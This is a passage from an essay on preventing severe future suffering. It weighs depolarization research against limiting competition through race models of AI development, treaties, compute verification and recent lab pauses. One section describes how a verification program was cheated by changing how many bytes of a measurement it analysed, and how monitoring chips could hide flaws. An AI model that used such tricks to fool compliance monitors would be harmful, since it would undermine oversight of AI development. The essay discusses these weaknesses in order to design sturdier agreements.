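Moderating political culture would mainly prevent agential suffering, especially the kind caused by hatred. Fewer people would want to torment their enemies, whether immediately or after winning a long competition. It could also make threats less dangerous, because a leader who doesn't consider the other side evil has less reason to carry out a horrific threat. Moderation might not affect some people with extreme views on punishment, because not all of them are fanatics.

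Reducing fanaticism would do much less for digital minds that suffer because their suffering is profitable. A manager whose company uses painful training methods might be open-minded, tolerant of political opponents and opposed to violence. Moderate voters might be more willing to consider banning such methods, but only if they believed that software can suffer, and programmes to reduce hostility between political parties don't try to persuade them of that.

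Limiting competition would mainly prevent incidental suffering and threats between rivals. If a ban on painful training applied to every company, humane companies would not be at a disadvantage for avoiding it. A world government or a strong agreement could protect states that refused to give in to threats, which would give others less reason to make such threats. But someone would have to write these rules with suffering in mind. A treaty that only restricted weapons could prevent many wartime atrocities without changing how anyone treated digital workers.

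When an owner punishes workers to make them more productive, their suffering is agential by definition, because the owner inflicts it on purpose. But the owner's motive is profit, so limiting competition would probably do more to prevent it than making the culture less fanatical. Reducing fanaticism would probably do more to prevent a secure regime from torturing heretics when it loses little by doing so, because the regime faces no competitive pressure to be cruel.

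## Whether political culture can be moderated

Most of the evidence on how to reduce fanaticism comes from programmes against ordinary partisan hostility. To help prevent s-risks, such a programme has to produce a lasting drop in hostility, and that drop has to make people less willing to use violence or break democratic rules. The effect also has to reach whoever ends up controlling powerful AI. Researchers have tested the earlier steps in large trials, mostly in the United States, but the last step seems largely untested.

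### Lowering hostility

In the largest trial, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues asked academics and activists for short treatments that people could complete online. They received 252 ideas from 17 countries and chose 25 with the help of 29 experts. They then randomly assigned 32,059 Democrats and Republicans to a treatment or a control condition.

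The study measured hostility in two ways. First, participants rated supporters of the other party on a 100-point scale from cold to warm. The treatments reduced hostility on this scale by an average of 5 points, which would undo about eight years of the rise in hostility since the late 1970s. Second, participants divided 50 cents between themselves and a stranger from the other party. The control group gave the stranger 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents.

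On the two measures combined, 23 of the 25 treatments worked. The most effective, a video of British people who got on well despite disagreeing about politics, reduced hostility by 10.5 points. A text describing most Americans as an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict did almost as well. Explaining how opponents had come to hold their views had a much smaller effect.

Meeting opponents in person may also help. In The Fulcrum's *Reducing hostility with cross-party conversations*, the organizers report that their 2019 discussions among more than 500 people around Philadelphia reduced partisan hostility by almost 20%.

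### How long the change lasts

About two weeks after their main trial, Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 participants again. Six of the ten treatments they followed up still reduced hostility, but the average effect had shrunk to 32% of its original size.

The broader literature looks similar. In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average effect of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three quarters of the effect disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two. The researchers also ran two new experiments, one giving 3,500 people several treatments at once and the other giving more than 5,000 people repeated "booster" treatments. Neither approach produced substantially larger or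 longer-lasting effects.

In another American experiment, however, three brief treatments spread over a week reduced hostility for at least a month. That is encouraging, but a month is very short compared with the time until any plausible lock-in.

Suppose that, to keep the effect going, everyone received a weekly treatment that lowered hostility by 5.4 points, and that three quarters of the accumulated effect wore off before the next one. Hostility would soon settle into a weekly cycle, 7.2 points below its old level just after each treatment and 1.8 points below just before the next. This is optimistic, since the booster experiment found little sign that repeated treatments add up. The benefit would also vanish within weeks if the programme ended.

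Most trials measure people individually, which could miss changes that spread between them. Larson and Lewis (2026) asked people in sixteen Ugandan villages to imagine life from the perspective of nearby refugees. Participants felt warmer towards refugees immediately afterwards, but their attitudes had changed substantially again two to three weeks later. Friends and neighbours could presumably strengthen or erase an effect, so a survey of treated individuals may overestimate or underestimate it.

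### Dislike, rule-breaking and violence

Partisan hostility is at most a mild form of one part of fanaticism, the division of humanity into "us" and "them". Participants in the megastudy also answered questions about violence and breaking democratic rules, which are closer to a fanatic's readiness to use any means. One question was whether their own party should reject the results of elections it loses.

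| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Average in control group | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction | Effect remaining after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan hostility | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 points | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 points | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 points | 53% |

The 53% figure for violence is less impressive than it looks because the initial effects were small. The follow-up tested ten of the initial effects on undemocratic practices and violence, and only one was still statistically significant.

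Voelkel and colleagues also checked whether the treatments that most reduced hostility were the ones that most reduced support for undemocratic practices and violence. The correlation was 0.25 for undemocratic practices and −0.02 for violence. Academics and practitioners in the field had expected correlations of around 0.5.

Some treatments improved one attitude but worsened another. The "exhausted majority" text made people less hostile but more supportive of undemocratic practices. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. The video included footage of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which many Republicans consider a legitimate protest.

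Correcting false beliefs about opponents worked more consistently. Participants who learned how few of their opponents supported undemocratic actions became less hostile and less willing to support such actions themselves, and their support for violence fell by 1.6 points. Statements from political leaders supporting democracy and opposing violence also helped a little. A charity worried about fanaticism should therefore choose treatments for their effect on violence and rule-breaking, even if other treatments make people feel warmer toward their opponents.

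Hostility had a clearer link with voting. Treatments that reduced it also tended to reduce willingness to vote for candidates who had violated democratic principles, with a correlation of 0.56. But only the four treatments with the largest effects on hostility had a statistically significant effect on this willingness, so weaker treatments may not be enough.

Other American experiments are mostly discouraging. *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2023) tested three earlier treatments on 8,385 people. One of them, thinking of a friend from the other party, made people less hostile but didn't reduce their antidemocratic attitudes, according to Scientific American. Five further experiments, with 12,341 participants in total, reduced hostility by about as much as it had risen over three decades, but found no evidence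 of an effect on many political outcomes. Reducing hostility doesn't seem to improve people's judgement about facts either. *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment* (Anderson, Byles and colleagues, 2026) reports that making people feel better about their opponents had no measurable effect on which true or false news stories they intended to share.

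Americans may be unusual, though. University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous* describes a 2026 study of about 18,000 people in nine democracies. Some participants read that supporters of their favourite and least favourite parties have a lot in common, and listed at least three similarities. The exercise made people about 10 points warmer towards their opponents in Britain and 7 points warmer in Poland, with smaller gains in Germany, Sweden and Italy. It had no noticeable effect in France, Spain or Brazil, and the small rise in the United States wasn't statistically significant.

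In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, the exercise also improved at least one attitude towards the political system, such as support for opponents' right to stand in elections or willingness to compromise. In Italy, several effects went in the wrong direction. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that too much polarization is dangerous. The results back his conclusion for discrimination and some democratic norms, but support for aggression against opponents didn't change in the combined sample.

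That doesn't necessarily show that support for violence can't be changed. Most people already reject violence, which leaves little room for improvement, and surveys can overstate support for it because bored participants answer at random. A change in the average is also very weak evidence about the few people who might kill for a cause.

The megastudy's eight outcomes also did not include how much punishment people thought their opponents deserved, which matters for agential suffering. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* argues that successful treatments work by making people either reconsider whom they blame or express their blame less strongly. Someone who has only learned to express blame less strongly may still believe that their opponents deserve to suffer.

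### Changing what politics rewards

If the effects of short treatments fade because people return to the same political environment, it makes sense to change that environment. Sean Westwood, who co-wrote *Why Depolarization is Hard*, told Dartmouth that efforts aimed at individuals will struggle as long as politics and the media reward outrage. Events seem to matter too. In one study, American party activists became less hostile after an election, whether or not they had spent election day with activists from the other party, and remained so two months later. Events can also make things worse. *The "folk hero" narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats' support for violence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of attitudes after Mangione's arrest over the assassination of the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Support for violence rose among Democrats, including violence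 against Republicans, who had nothing to do with the case.

The political scientist Lee Drutman favours proportional representation for American elections. Each district would elect several members, and parties would win seats roughly in proportion to their votes. In a two-party system with one seat per district, anything that hurts one party helps the other, so attacking the opposition is an easy way to win. Under proportional representation, voters could leave a party they disliked without helping its main rival, and parties that expected to govern together would have a reason to stay on good terms.

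Comparisons between countries give this some support. Supporters of parties that have governed together tend to dislike each other less, and proportional systems that share power may make losing an election less threatening. But among the nine democracies, Poland has proportional elections and high hostility, while Brazil concentrates power in a directly elected president and has low hostility. The countries also differ in many other ways, and parties may form coalitions because their supporters already get along, so the comparisons don't establish how much a reform would reduce American hostility.

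The effect on fanaticism is harder to predict. Suppose 20% of voters support a fanatical movement. Under proportional representation, it could win about 20% of the seats and would need partners to govern. In a two-party system, the same voters could make up 40% of one party's supporters, which might be enough to choose the party's candidate if moderates split their votes. That candidate could then win full control of the government with the help of voters who disliked the other party more.

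A fanatical party with 5% of the vote might win no seats in a two-party system, but proportional representation could give it a public platform and sometimes the deciding votes in parliament. Weimar Germany's proportional elections did not prevent the Nazis from coming to power. Requiring a minimum share of the vote can keep very small parties out of parliament, but it doesn't stop a large fanatical party.

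Electoral reform has a big advantage over short treatments because its incentives would last as long as the rules did. But it would be much harder to achieve, because the politicians who would have to approve it won under the existing rules. Researchers' recommendations also deserve some caution. According to *What to do about polarization*, a summary of a systematic review, 41 studies made recommendations that their own analyses didn't support, and only one based its recommendation for reducing polarization on its own evidence.

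### Working with people who are already fanatics

Deradicalization programmes, which try to lead people away from violent movements, deal with fanaticism more directly. They typically offer some mix of counselling, religious or political discussion, education and help finding work. Their results are hard to interpret because participants often choose whether to join and because few people commit another violent offence.

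Suppose a programme has no effect. Prisoners who volunteer for it already had a 2% chance of committing another violent offence, while those who refuse have a 10% chance. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the programme cut violent reoffending by four fifths, when it had only attracted less dangerous prisoners. Staff can create the same problem by admitting the most cooperative prisoners, and parole boards can create it by releasing only those who seem to have changed.

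Random assignment would solve this, but it requires a lot of people. If 5% of released prisoners would normally reoffend and a programme halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few countries hold that many prisoners convicted of ideological violence. Authorities may also be unwilling to deny some of them a programme that might prevent an attack.

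Researchers can measure attitudes instead, since these vary more than reoffending does. But prisoners who want early release have a reason to give the answers assessors want. Former members of a movement might also stop using violence without changing their beliefs. That could be a complete success for a prison service but only a partial one for someone worried about s-risks, because a patient fanatic who renounced violence might still use powerful AI to punish enemies later. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that many followers join such movements in search of meaning and certainty, so helping them find these elsewhere may work for some people. But we can infer little from this about committed leaders, who are unlikely to enter a programme while they hold power.

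### Chatbots and social media feeds

AI could make moderation cheaper, because a chatbot can talk to millions of people every day. It also lets researchers separate a speaker's party from the speaker's position, which usually go together in political conversations. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot took the role of a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

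The study measured affective polarization as the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. This gap was smallest after conversations that defied expectations. Compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed with them, talking to a member of the other party who agreed with them reduced the gap by 5.3 points, or about 11% of its original size. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt colder towards their own side.

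The changes in affective polarization had disappeared when participants took a second survey at least four weeks later. The only effect that remained was that people who had talked to a disagreeing member of their own party saw their party's views as further from their own. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot that shares its user's politics and always agrees makes that user more hostile than using no chatbot would.

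Participants found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying. If companies compete for users, one that made its chatbot more challenging might lose customers to one that didn't. Competition could therefore undermine a cultural remedy even if it worked.

Social media feeds can make users slightly warmer or colder towards the other party. In a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers changed how often 1,256 users saw posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Users who saw fewer of these posts became about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became colder by a similar amount. Because people see their feeds every day, a permanent change might keep the effects from fading, but the experiment was too short to confirm that.

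None of these studies selected people for extreme beliefs. The studies of voters therefore can't rule out that a chatbot might calm ordinary voters but tell committed fanatics whatever they want to hear.

### What could matter by the time values are fixed

The direct effect of a single short treatment will almost certainly be negligible by the time of lock-in. Even if the effect halved only once a year, far slower than researchers have observed, a reduction of 5.4 points would shrink to about 0.005 points in ten years. A reform that kept hostility just one point lower while in force would have about 200 times as large an effect after ten years, if it were still in force.

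A brief effect could still have lasting consequences if it came just before a close election that decided who governs when transformative AI arrives. If one candidate openly rejected democratic rules, reducing support for that candidate for two weeks might matter a great deal. Because hostility is linked to voting for undemocratic candidates, this is the most plausible way for short treatments to influence the far future. But the donor would have to recognize the decisive election in advance, and the effect might be weaker in a real campaign than in an online survey, because voters would also see many messages pushing the other way.

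The people who control powerful AI might include heads of government, military officers and senior staff at AI companies. The trials mostly tested ordinary people, who can influence such leaders through elections, and perhaps through the culture in which future leaders grow up. Voters have much less influence over a dictator or a company's founder. The focus on Americans may be less of a drawback here, because many leading AI companies are American. But in American trials, reducing hostility has mostly done little to improve democratic attitudes.

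Political culture can probably be moderated to some extent, but short online treatments look like a poor way to spend money on preventing s-risks. Electoral reform, civic education and changes to social media feeds are more likely to have lasting effects, though the evidence that they would reduce fanaticism is thin. If lock-in is only a few years away, even successful reforms of elections or schools may come too late to change who holds power. Working directly with the small number of people and institutions likely to control AI would then make more sense. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* likewise gives higher priority to AI-related measures.

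## Whether competition can be limited

The people who control powerful AI will probably have rivals, and even moderate leaders can get drawn into a race that none of them wants. To limit competition, they would have to agree on limits and keep to them, or live in a world where they could safely ignore their rivals.

### Why rivals miss deals that would help both

War is an extreme example of a failure to agree. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why wars happen at all. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer. In his example, two states have to divide $100. If they go to war over it, each spends $20 and has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

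One reason they might still fight is that each side knows things the other doesn't. If both states believe they have a 75% chance of winning, each will demand at least $55, and $100 isn't enough for both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces, and it knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about this, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

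The other main reason is that states can't bind themselves to keep their promises. A concession may strengthen a rival, which can then demand more. The problem is especially bad when attacking first brings an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

Suppose that whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each state then needs more than $45 to leave the other alone, so only splits close to even are stable. If the attacker wins 75% of the time, each needs more than $55, and no split is stable. Both would still prefer an even split to a war, but neither could trust the other to stick to it. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer deals are stable.

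*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this analysis to AI and argues that both problems, especially the lack of binding commitments, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. If a country expects AI to give its rival overwhelming power, it has little reason to trust the rival's promise of restraint, because nobody could enforce that promise afterwards.

Fearon is less convinced by a further explanation for war, that some stakes can't be divided. Only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain, but the loser could accept money, a concession on another issue or a turn on the throne later. When leaders refuse such arrangements, the obstacle is usually domestic politics. Similarly, only one competitor can be first to build superintelligent AI, but the winner could in principle share what it gained.

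### How fanaticism makes bargaining harder

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* examines five causes of war, drawing partly on Fearon, and argues that fanaticism worsens four of them but probably has little effect on the fifth, private information.

Fanatics tend to overestimate their chances. When ISIS set out to create a caliphate in 2014, it had perhaps tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of around $2 billion, against a coalition backed by the United States, which spent hundreds of billions on its military. Overconfidence on one side can be enough to prevent a deal. In Fearon's example, a state that is certain of victory demands at least $80. Even if its opponent is realistic and would accept $31, the two amounts add up to more than the $100 they have to divide.

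Fanatics also hold more sacred values, meaning values they refuse to trade for anything else. The Temple Mount in Jerusalem is the holiest site in Judaism, and the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam, stands on it. People who consider sovereignty over such a place sacred may treat any compromise as a betrayal, and attempts to bargain with them can backfire. Imperial Japan arguably saw surrender in a similar way, since it fought on after losing its navy and air force and surrendered only after the second atomic bomb. Fearon is probably right that few issues are indivisible by nature, but sacred values can make people refuse to divide issues that could be divided.

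Leaders who don't suffer the harms of war have less reason to avoid it, and fanatics in power nearly always establish the kind of autocracy that protects them from those harms. Sometimes their followers want war as well. Tens of thousands of people from more than eighty countries travelled to Syria to join ISIS. Fearon's puzzle assumes that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake, which may not be true of some fanatics.

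Finally, people tend to believe fanatics' threats more than their promises, which makes binding agreements even harder to make. The paper suggests that war broke out between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because Finland couldn't trust the Soviet government not to demand more territory later.

This account is plausible, but it rests on selected examples, some of which have other explanations. Finland would have had reason to worry about any much stronger neighbour that wanted strategic territory. Moderate states face the same commitment problem, so moderating political culture would make agreements easier to reach, but they would still need enforcement.

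Assadi gives a more general reason why culture matters for coordination. If everyone had exactly the same goal, what is good for one actor would not conflict with what is good for all. Values might converge because people discover that they mostly disagreed about facts, or because careful reflection leads them to similar moral views. Both possibilities are speculative, but fanatics would presumably slow either process because they refuse to reconsider their beliefs.

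### A race between developers

Most AI developers are choosing how much care to take while others try to overtake them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of this choice.

Each of *n* teams has a random skill level between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If *µ* is large, skill affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

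A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added to the risk for nothing. This costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop adjusting their safety when the gain equals the cost:

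*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

Every team chooses complete safety if *µ* is at least as large as *en*, the enmity between teams multiplied by the number of teams. Otherwise, for a given *µ*, the risk depends only on *en*, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows only its own skill *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so less skilled teams take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. A leader with a close rival therefore has to cut corners to stay ahead. For *µ* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

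| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be an unskilled team that took risks. At *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

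Enmity is especially relevant to the choice between moderating culture and limiting competition. It is one of the variables that determine how dangerous a race is, so reducing it could make the race safer even if nobody dropped out or signed a treaty. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

Enmity in the model, however, measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be, which isn't the same as affective polarization. A government could dread the victory of a regime that tortures its opponents without feeling any hatred. Making that regime less fanatical would then reduce the government's enmity too, and for good reason. But there is little evidence that treatments against polarization would change how developers or heads of government see their rivals. The model also leaves out enmity above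 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, as some fanatics might.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a similar race. Participants often chose the unsafe option, even when the risk was highest, because it was faster and paid more. The experiment supports the basic mechanism, though taking a risk in a game is very different from risking a real catastrophe.

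It isn't obvious how many teams are really in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Presumably only a few of the 72 could have led the race, but a careless team needs less skill to win than a careful one.

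### Secrets and shared discoveries

Fearon's analysis and the race model seem to have opposite implications for sharing information. In Fearon's account, secrets prevent deals, whereas in the race model, knowing more about one's rivals makes the race more dangerous. They differ because teams in the race model can't negotiate. If they could, they might need to know each other's abilities to agree on anything, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder.

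Labs might slow down if they shared their discoveries, which is different from revealing who is ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning, but its rivals bear much of the added risk. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the risk its own research added. In the model, the labs then slow down as much as they would under a common rule.

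In practice, publication would fall well short of this. Labs would publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and foreign rivals would read whatever they released. Open publication might also help people misuse the technology, which could be a serious problem if some of them are fanatics.

In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule limiting every lab's research would stretch this period to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

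These numbers depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that labs in the model race at an assumed speed. The model is useful for comparing policies under those assumptions, but it provides no evidence about how fast real labs race or how likely a catastrophe is.

### Two treaties

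The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of countries giving up a useful technology together. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, because they were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. Assadi cites the campaign against CFCs as a case of successful coordination without a world government.

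Several things made it easier to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Companies developed substitutes at a tolerable cost, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country couldn't gain much by refusing to join. Scientists could also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one of these, CFC-11, had been rising again. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

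The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979, anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

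Giving up biological weapons had also seemed a fairly small sacrifice. The United States had already renounced them in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value and had nuclear weapons. Having little to lose can make countries willing to sign a treaty, but it won't stop a government that privately sees a larger advantage in cheating.

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on both the value of cheating and the chance of detection. Suppose cheating is worth 10 units to a country if undetected and brings a penalty if detected. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 90 units for cheating to be a loss on average. With an 80% chance, it need only exceed 2.5 units. If undetected cheating is worth only 1 unit, these thresholds fall to 9 and 0.25 units.

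Two treaties are too few to show what makes agreements work, and these differ in other ways too. Most countries seem to have obeyed the biological weapons ban even though it has no inspections, perhaps because such weapons can infect the side that uses them. The Soviet case also fits the argument that fanatical regimes have fewer scruples about breaking taboos. A treaty depends more on verification when a regime's scruples are less reliable.

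### Checking an AI agreement

An AI agreement would probably require its parties to give up much more than the Montreal Protocol did, because developers and governments expect enormous profits and military advantages from AI. But cheating might be easier to detect than a secret biological weapons programme, at least for now. Training the most advanced models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that house them use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could therefore count chips and measure power use.

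It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Gan points out that labs use the same hardware to serve customers, build stronger AI models and do safety research. A common rule like the one in the model would limit only the share used to build stronger AI models, so inspectors would have to distinguish these uses without learning the labs' secrets. Researchers have proposed security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Some of this technology doesn't exist yet, and none of it has been tested against a powerful state determined to cheat. Better algorithms could also let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips, which would make the work easier to hide.

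Rules against suffering would be even harder. An inspector could confirm that a company had stayed below a limit on computing power without learning whether its training methods were painful. Countries would first have to agree on which systems can suffer and what counts as a sign of suffering.

Assadi's caution about enforcement systems that rivals build together applies here too. The winner of the contest on nuclear disarmament code cheated by changing how many bytes of a measurement the program analysed, which a reader of the code could easily miss. Lennart Heim, whom Assadi cites, notes that the trick might have failed in a programming language that lets people prove what their code does. But the rivals could still misunderstand what they had proved. A monitoring chip would raise the same worry, because whoever designed or made it could hide a flaw in it.

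Assadi is somewhat hopeful about zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to show that it obeyed a rule without handing over its model. But he thinks it is premature to assume that future technology will favour transparency over deception.

Someone also has to act when inspectors find a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds this help from those it believes are trying to build nuclear weapons. Assadi considers such incentives fairly weak. A similar body for AI could offer access to chips or advanced models, but this would give little incentive to a country that could make its own.

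### Making defence easier

If defence were much easier than attack, states could safely ignore their rivals without trusting them. Fearon's example shows how this would also make peace more stable. If an attacker wins only 30% of the time, attacking is worth $10, so neither side has a reason to break an agreement that gives it more than that, which includes every split between $10 and $90.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have argued that as attackers and defenders both invest more, the balance can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, suppose a software program has ten serious flaws, and the attacker and defender are equally likely to find each one. The attacker needs to find at least one flaw that the defender has missed.

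| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 99% | 9% |

If AI made both sides better at finding flaws, software would become much less secure before it became safer. The table also shows a favorable case for defenders, in which they fix every flaw they find in time. A state that was vulnerable during the middle period might not survive until software became safer.

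Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that people should speed up defensive technologies, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. The proposal has a practical advantage over treaties, because a donor or company can start without anyone's permission and without checking whether rivals are doing the same.

The main difficulty is that defensive technologies also help attackers. A tool that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Assadi gives the example of a system that blocks nuclear missiles. If only one country had it, that country could use its own nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation and might be able to conquer the world. A defensive technology therefore makes the world more stable only if enough states get it at about the same time.

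Many defensive technologies also protect people from only one kind of pressure. Better vaccines would not help a company that loses customers because it refuses to use digital workers that suffer. Only a defence strong enough to let a state ignore its economic decline would remove that pressure, and it would protect cruel regimes too.

Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that the world might need the ability to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. That would require the kind of international control that a purely defensive strategy tries to avoid.

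### Agreements and pauses in 2026

The measures AI developers have accepted so far are mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI.

Gan's model therefore predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The audits might reduce the danger by making labs work more on safety. But even if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, compared with 5% in the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to 54%. A common rule on speed lowers it far more. The difference might be much smaller in reality, but it is a good reason not to count an agreement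 on safety audits as a limit on competition.

Some developers have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept a delay even during a race, but the pauses didn't bind other developers.

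In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The industry therefore gets only part of the safety benefit, and the careful lab becomes less likely to win. If only careful labs pause, the pause can shift power towards careless ones. Even a single pause could decide a race where the winner takes everything, although the company that pauses wouldn't fall further behind every year as North did.

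*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) describes an agreement to hold talks on advanced AI, which the United States announced along with a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one country mistaking an accident for an attack. It would do much less about commitment problems, because talking doesn't make promises enforceable. The talks may still help prepare for a stronger agreement, which is the kind of benefit Dafoe expects from early work on international control.

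### Slowing a race and ending selection

If governments agreed on a binding limit like the one in Gan's model, which adds 51 months to the race, it could prevent many accidents but would have very little effect on long-run selection. If North would otherwise lose 1% of its resources a year relative to South, preventing that loss completely for 51 months would save it about one percentage point of the world's resources. Once the limit expired, North's share would start to shrink as before.

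The benefits of a temporary limit would mostly come from how people used the extra time. Four years might be enough to test verification technology or negotiate a longer agreement. The delay could also make moderating culture more valuable by giving cultural reforms a better chance to take effect before lock-in, especially for people who expect transformative AI so soon that electoral reform would otherwise come too late.

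In Gan's model, however, slowing down reduces the risk only if the additional safety knowledge outweighs the danger of living longer with risky systems. Gaining much time also takes a large cut in research, because computing power keeps growing. If a lab cut its research share from 50% to 25%, it would reach the final level of capability after 22 months instead of 18.

Ending selection permanently is a much larger task. An agreement would have to survive changes of government and new technologies, and cover every practice that gave an advantage to those willing to cause suffering. A limit on the speed of AI research wouldn't stop companies from competing to use the cheapest digital workers afterwards. A ban on painful training would address that more directly, but it would need inspectors and penalties for as long as the practice remained profitable.

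A world government might be able to enforce such a ban, but it could also make bad decisions permanent. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable. Since competition has ended some of the worst regimes, people who wanted to stop selection permanently would need another way to correct their rulers' mistakes.

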